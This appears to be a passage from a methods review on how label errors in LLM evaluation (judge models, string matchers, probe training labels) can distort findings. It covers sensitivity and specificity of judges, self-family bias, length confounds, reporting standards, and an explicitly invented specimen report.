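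Some of sAwMIL's advantage probably comes from training on the third class, which was absent from the standard probes' training data. A simpler classifier trained on all three labels did about as well when it used only a statement's last token. Either classifier might also have learned to detect made-up names, which isn't the same as detecting that the model lacks knowledge of a real city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to validate the invented statements as stand-ins for missing knowledge.

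The remedy also doesn't fix the original problem for real statements. A true statement about an obscure French town is labeled "true" whether or not the model has learned about the town. The conformal guarantee also applies to these dataset labels, so it can't show that the probe's output matches the model's knowledge.

### Labels for uncertainty and final answers

Some researchers train probes to predict a model's uncertainty, which they can compute without reference answers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report that probes trained on entropy failed to separate TruthfulQA's correct answers from its wrong ones. Much of this failure comes from the labels, because even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would separate the answers no better than entropy does. On the four models compared, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52, and semantic entropy had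 0.55 to 0.60. Probes trained on correctness labels reached 0.80 to 0.94 on the same models.

TruthfulQA's misconceptions make it an unusually hard test for uncertainty. On three datasets of more ordinary questions, Qwen2-7B's own estimate of whether an answer was true scored an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the correctness probes. Labels based on the model's confidence may therefore work on ordinary questions but fail on misconceptions.

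Correctness labels can also group together cases that a researcher needs to distinguish. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions that two Qwen3 models gave to hard math problems. They restarted each solution from several points and counted how often the model reached the right answer. Some of the problems were beyond the model from the start. In other solutions, one step made success very unlikely. In the rest, called near misses, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested.

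On the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on whether the final answer was correct gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the failed solutions that one step had ruined, but to only 47% of the near misses. A randomly chosen ruined solution scored higher than a randomly chosen near miss with probability 0.76.

Another probe used the same activations, but the researchers replaced its labels on wrong solutions with the success rates from the restarts. The probability fell to 0.40, which reversed the order. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, the activations must have contained some sign of the difference, even though the first probe gave ruined solutions high scores.

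### Evidence that probes find correctness

Cho and colleagues' work on TruthfulQA provides the strongest evidence that activations contain more than the model's own estimate of whether an answer is true. People wrote TruthfulQA's answers and marked them correct or incorrect, so the labels didn't depend on a string matcher or model judge. Across 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. For Qwen2-7B, the probe reached 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the model's own estimate, so the probe can't have only copied that estimate.

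Cho and colleagues also ruled out some simple alternative explanations. A probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54, and the main method still reached 0.93 on paraphrased answers to new questions. Shifting Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction produced error rates on held-out questions from 52% to 61%, depending on the sign and size of the shift. Shifts along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

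Poor transfer to other datasets weakens the case that probes trained on correctness labels detect correctness in general. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, but probes trained separately on each dataset worked well. Two explanations fit these results. The TruthfulQA probes may have learned what common misconceptions look like. Cho and colleagues instead cite the separate probes' success as evidence that the signal for correctness points in a different direction in each dataset.

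The other studies provide more limited support. In Lu's regression, correct answers scored higher when the verdict was held fixed. Subhnil and colleagues' probe predicted final correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier given only features of the text. The gain was probably real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum they had set in advance. Stacey and colleagues' best simple probe for Llama's short answers scored 0.63 on familiar data, slightly better than the 0.57 from using the probability of the model's answer, which needs no training. On unfamiliar data, the probe scored 0.26 to 0.46, and the untrained method was better.

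Training probes on several datasets together improved transfer in Cho and colleagues' tests. For the five instruction-tuned models, average AUROC on a held-out dataset rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. But Qwen2-7B's own verdicts were already very accurate on these ordinary question sets, so a probe that followed the verdict would have transferred well too. Testing the jointly trained probes on conflict cases like Lu's would show which signal they use.

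## Checking whether a finding depends on the labels, and reporting label error

Authors and reviewers can test whether a result would still hold with different labels. The table lists six tests in a practical order. The first two use answers the study already has and need no new human labels.

| Test | Result that counts against the finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Recompute it with one label source that mostly rejects correct answers and one that mostly accepts wrong answers | Its direction changes |
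| 2. Vary each threshold over the range that published studies use | Its direction or the ranking depends on the threshold |
| 3. Have people label a random sample of the answers on which the sources disagree | People mostly side with the source under which the finding disappears |
| 4. Compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity between the models or groups | The differences are large enough to produce the gap |
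| 5. Try answer length or another trivial predictor | It does as well as the proposed method, or the gap vanishes among answers of similar length |
| 6. Examine cases where rival explanations predict opposite results | The results follow the rival explanation |

### Other label sources and thresholds

The 900 human-labeled answers from Valjakka and colleagues illustrate the first two tests. The table gives each model's hallucination rate under different labels, calculated from the study's error counts.

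| Label source | Main error | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | rejects correct answers | 57.3% | 67.0% | 89.3% |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | accepts wrong answers | 31.3% | 30.3% | 28.0% |
| Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | rejects correct answers | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Entailment model, threshold 0.01 | varies by model | 58.0% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
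| *Human annotator* | | *38.0%* | *44.7%* | *51.0%* |

Suppose a study finds that Gemma hallucinates least. The finding holds under GPT-5-mini's labels, but ROUGE-L's labels reverse the order, so it fails the first test. The human labels still support the finding. ROUGE-L accepted 81 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers as correct, compared with 46 of Gemma's 114. Failing this test is therefore a reason to look at the answers, but it doesn't refute the finding.

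Thresholds need the same treatment, as the entailment model shows. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts Mistral's apparent hallucination rate by more than half and makes the worst model look like the best. At 0.5, the entailment model rejects nearly everything, so its labels can hardly separate the three models. Results from a label source that is close to chance are weak evidence for or against a finding.

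### Having people settle the disagreements

When label sources disagree, researchers should have people label a random sample of both disputed and undisputed answers, weighted as in the earlier example. They then recompute the finding with the error rates from that sample.

Replacing labels only within the sample is a much weaker check. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests whether AI agents write accurate bibliography entries. String matching labeled 94.1% of the fields, such as author or year, and a model judge labeled the rest. A person relabeled 521 of the judged fields and agreed with the judge on 419. Substituting the human labels changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

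That result was almost guaranteed. The 521 fields were 15% of those the judge had labeled, which implies about 59,000 fields in total. Even if all 102 disagreements had shifted accuracy in the same direction, they would have changed it by only 0.17 points. The same disagreement rate across every judged field could change it by up to about 1.2 points. The study also found that the models kept the same ranking on the fields that needed no judge, which is more convincing evidence.

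People should also check the label that enters the final calculation, because errors can accumulate when it combines several decisions. If a label depends on five independent decisions that are each right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several judge decisions into each label and validates the combined label for this reason.

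### When the judge treats two models differently

Suppose models A and B are both 85% accurate. A judge has a specificity of 0.8 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.93 on A's answers and 0.90 on B's, perhaps because B hedges more. The judge accepts these shares of their answers:

$$p_A = 0.93 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 82.05\%$$

$$p_B = 0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 79.5\%$$

Model A appears to lead by about 2.6 points, although there is no true difference.

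Researchers can run this calculation backwards to find how much label error would erase an observed gap. If both models have the same true accuracy $t$, the measured gap is

$$g = t\,(q_{1A}-q_{1B}) - (1-t)\,(q_{0A}-q_{0B})$$

where $q_1$ is sensitivity and $q_0$ is specificity. If specificity is equal, a sensitivity difference of $g/t$ produces the whole gap. If sensitivity is equal, it takes a specificity difference of $g/(1-t)$, with the judge more lenient toward the apparent leader. In practice $t$ comes from a human-checked sample. For an observed gap of 5 points:

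| Shared true accuracy | Sensitivity difference that erases the gap | Specificity difference that erases the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 85% | 5.9 points | 33 points |
| 95% | 5.3 points | 100 points |

For accurate models, a reviewer should therefore worry mainly about correct answers that the judge rejects.

A real judge's error rates can differ between models by more than these amounts. Under the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 8.6% of Gemma's acceptable answers (16 of 186) but 27.2% of Mistral's (40 of 147). This widened the gap between the two models' hallucination rates from 13 points to 21. Across the four OpenAI and Anthropic judges in that study, the false rejection rates for the two models differed by 5 to 19 points. Differences of that size would create an apparent gap of 5 to 16 points between two models that are both 85% accurate. Mistral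 wrote longer answers, though, and judges would probably treat models with similar styles more equally.

Ruling out a small difference takes many human labels. In the example with models A and B, estimating the sensitivity difference to within 3 points would require about 660 correct answers from each model, which means having humans label about 780 answers from each. Those labels alone would measure the accuracy gap to within about 3.5 points.

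*RealityTest* (2026), which studies whether chatbots admit to being AI, checked its grader on each model separately. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the Anthropic model no systematic advantage in this check. This is the right comparison, but with only about 60 responses per model, it could easily have missed a five-point difference.

Judge error can also differ between experimental conditions. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models uphold research integrity when requests are worded in five different ways. Its judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the majority of three annotators on 90.8% of audited responses, but agreement was lowest for the wording the study calls covert, where the annotators also agreed least with one another. A comparison between covert and other requests therefore relies on labels of unequal quality.

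### Judges that favor their own family

One cause of unequal error is that a judge may favor answers from its own developer's models. This is hard to measure because the judge may pick those answers often only because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted judgment of the same answer.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compare judges with one another instead. Judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) chose between pairs of answers from the same families, but no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers only 49.7%, but the others gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore supported their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges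 did.

Viewed alone, Qwen's judge appears heavily biased because it supported Qwen much more than other families, while Yi's judge appears neutral. Most of that difference came from the quality of the answers. With the answering family held fixed, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a top-ten list from the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

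These were weak judges. They reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places, and they matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time. They were also choosing the better of two answers, which leaves more room for preference than comparing a short answer with a reference, so the effect on correctness labels may well be smaller.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers. The judges may be responding to familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family as to other text, and adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The analysis doesn't establish that familiarity causes the preference.

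Some judge models favor their own outputs and others don't. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated a positive self-bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for two older Claude models, and a negative one for Llama 3 8B. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge and have to check the judge's errors on each model it scores.

### Length and other rival explanations

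Answer length can predict the labels either because wrong answers are longer or because the labels are biased against long answers. To check for bias, researchers can take only the answers that people accepted and see whether the judge rejects the long ones more often.

Comparing short wrong answers with long correct ones is a sharper test of whether a detector tracks correctness or length. A detector that tracks correctness should give the short wrong answers higher scores, and one that tracks length should give them lower scores. In the earlier constructed example with 100 answers, word count outranked a useful detector under the string matcher's labels, with an AUROC of 0.83 to the detector's 0.70. If people label the answers and the researchers make only this comparison, word count's AUROC is 0 and the useful detector's stays at 0.80. As with the conflict cases used to test probes, the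 result shows whether length or correctness explains the scores, but not how well a detector works on ordinary answers.

### Which findings usually survive

Large gaps between models are the safest findings, because only a large difference in judge error could create them. According to the human labels, Gemma's hallucination rate was 13 points lower than Mistral's, and six of the seven judges gave the same order under the correctness prompt. Llama's rate was 6 points lower than Mistral's, and only four of the judges gave that order. The size of a gap is less stable than its direction. Across the judges, Mistral's rate ranged from 10 points below Gemma's to 21 points above it.

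A judge's mistakes can distort very low error rates even if it makes them at the same rate for every model. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model that halves its hallucination rate from 2% to 1% then appears to go from 6.9% to 6.0%, a fall of only about one-seventh.

Absolute rates depend on the criterion as well as on label error, which makes comparisons across papers especially unreliable. A paper that tested Gemma with GPT-5-mini as the judge and the faithfulness prompt would have reported a hallucination rate of 57.3%. Another that tested Mistral with the same judge but the correctness prompt would have reported 53.7%. A reader comparing the two papers would conclude that Gemma was worse. Lee and colleagues warn that some apparent progress in published work may come from such differences in evaluation.

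### When agreement or disagreement misleads

A finding that holds under every label source can still be wrong if the sources share an error. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined 49 healthcare studies, 27 of which used only GPT-family judges. They argue that a judge will miss medical errors that come from gaps in its own training, and that agreement measures can't distinguish accurate grading from shared gaps in knowledge. The review doesn't measure how often judges miss errors for this reason.

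Human checks can also share the judge's errors. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, annotators audited 450 labels without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 419 of them. But they used the same instructions and reference answers as the judge, so the audit can't reveal errors in either.

Two labels can disagree without either being wrong. In the bibliography study, the judge marked an entry false if it gave the identifier of a paper's preprint and the reference gave the published version's. The human annotator marked it partly correct because both identifiers lead to the same work. The judge's label suits a journal that needs exact references, and the human label suits a reader who wants to find the paper. A result that appears under only one of these labels may still be sound as a finding about what that label measures.

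Adjusting a judge to match one expert can make its labels worse when experts disagree. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Li and colleagues report similar agreement scores between models and physicians (0.57 to 0.71) and between physicians (0.57 to 0.73). Adjusting the judge to match a single physician would mostly replace one set of disputable labels with another. Researchers should drop a finding when they have evidence that label error explains it, not merely because another set of labels leads to a different result.

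### How many studies check their labels

Most studies that use model judges don't report a comparison with people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 text-generation papers from four conferences. Use of model judges rose from less than 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly validated a judge against human evaluation. Over all years, 254 of the 679 papers with a judge (37.4%) did so.

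Of the 179 papers that used both people and a judge without comparing them, about three-quarters could have made the comparison, because both had assessed at least one of the same qualities. The survey's percentages are approximate because they also come from model-written labels. Those labels agreed with human readers on whether a paper had validated its judge in 88.9% of 90 papers.

In the healthcare review, 13 of the 49 studies involved no human experts and 36 reported no test for bias. Two tested whether a judge favored its own output, one tested for length bias, and none tested whether a judge's labels changed over time.

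### What reporting standards ask for

The most specific published standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report who wrote the answer key or grading guide and how they checked its quality. If a model graded the answers, the report should name the model, describe any changes to it, include an example prompt and state how closely the model agreed with human graders or another automatic grader.

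STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer that never validated its grader can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. The standard also accepts a single agreement statistic, and its example text reports a correlation of about 0.8. Readers can't tell from that number how many correct answers the grader rejects, or whether it treats two models equally.

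*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) contains a broader list of 45 questions for studies that use model judges. The questions cover the criterion and what it misses, the judge's version and access date, the prompt, and how the researchers turned the judge's output into a score. Researchers using the list are also asked to report disaggregated results and evidence of validity, but they choose which error measure to use.

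Government bodies have also begun to address labels. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the work of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, whose *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for public comment until March 2026. The network tells evaluators to validate automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and use the same criteria and graders for every model. Using the same grader is necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient, as the example of unequal sensitivity shows.

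### A specimen report

A report on labels can fit in one table. The invented study below compares two models on 5,300 trivia questions, and people checked the answers to a random 300 of them.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Factual correctness: the answer must identify the right thing and state nothing false. True details missing from the reference are acceptable. |
| Label source and version | Judge J, version of September 14, 2026, accessed in October 2026. It comes from a different developer than either model. |
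| Full prompt | "Compare the answer with the reference. Reply 'correct' if it gives the reference answer and contains no false statement. Accept true additions. Otherwise reply 'incorrect'." The question, reference and answer follow. |
| Threshold | None. The judge returns one of two labels. We reran 11 unreadable replies, and all 11 then gave a label. |
| Refusals | Counted as incorrect: 102 for model A and 87 for model B. |
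| Sensitivity | A: 236 of 254 correct answers accepted (92.9%). B: 230 of 256 (89.8%). |
| Specificity | A: 37 of 46 wrong answers rejected (80.4%). B: 35 of 44 (79.5%). |
| Human agreement | Two people labeled 200 of the checked answers independently, with web access, and agreed on 192 (kappa 0.84). A third settled the rest. |
| Raw accuracy, 5,000 unchecked answers | A: 82.2% ± 1.1. B: 79.5% ± 1.1. |
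| Corrected accuracy (PPI++) | A: 85.0% ± 3.1. B: 85.2% ± 3.2. |
| Item-level labels | Released for all questions: reference, both answers, judge's raw output and any human labels. |
| Conclusion | The raw labels favor A by 2.7 points. The corrected results give no evidence that either model is more accurate. |

With a true accuracy of about 85%, the 3.1-point difference in sensitivity would produce a gap of 2.6 points, almost the whole raw lead, so the study can't rule out label error as the explanation. But the sample doesn't prove that the judge treats the models unequally, because the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity is about ±4.9 points. Releasing the item-level labels lets other researchers add human checks to the same answers, or relabel them under another criterion, without running the models again.
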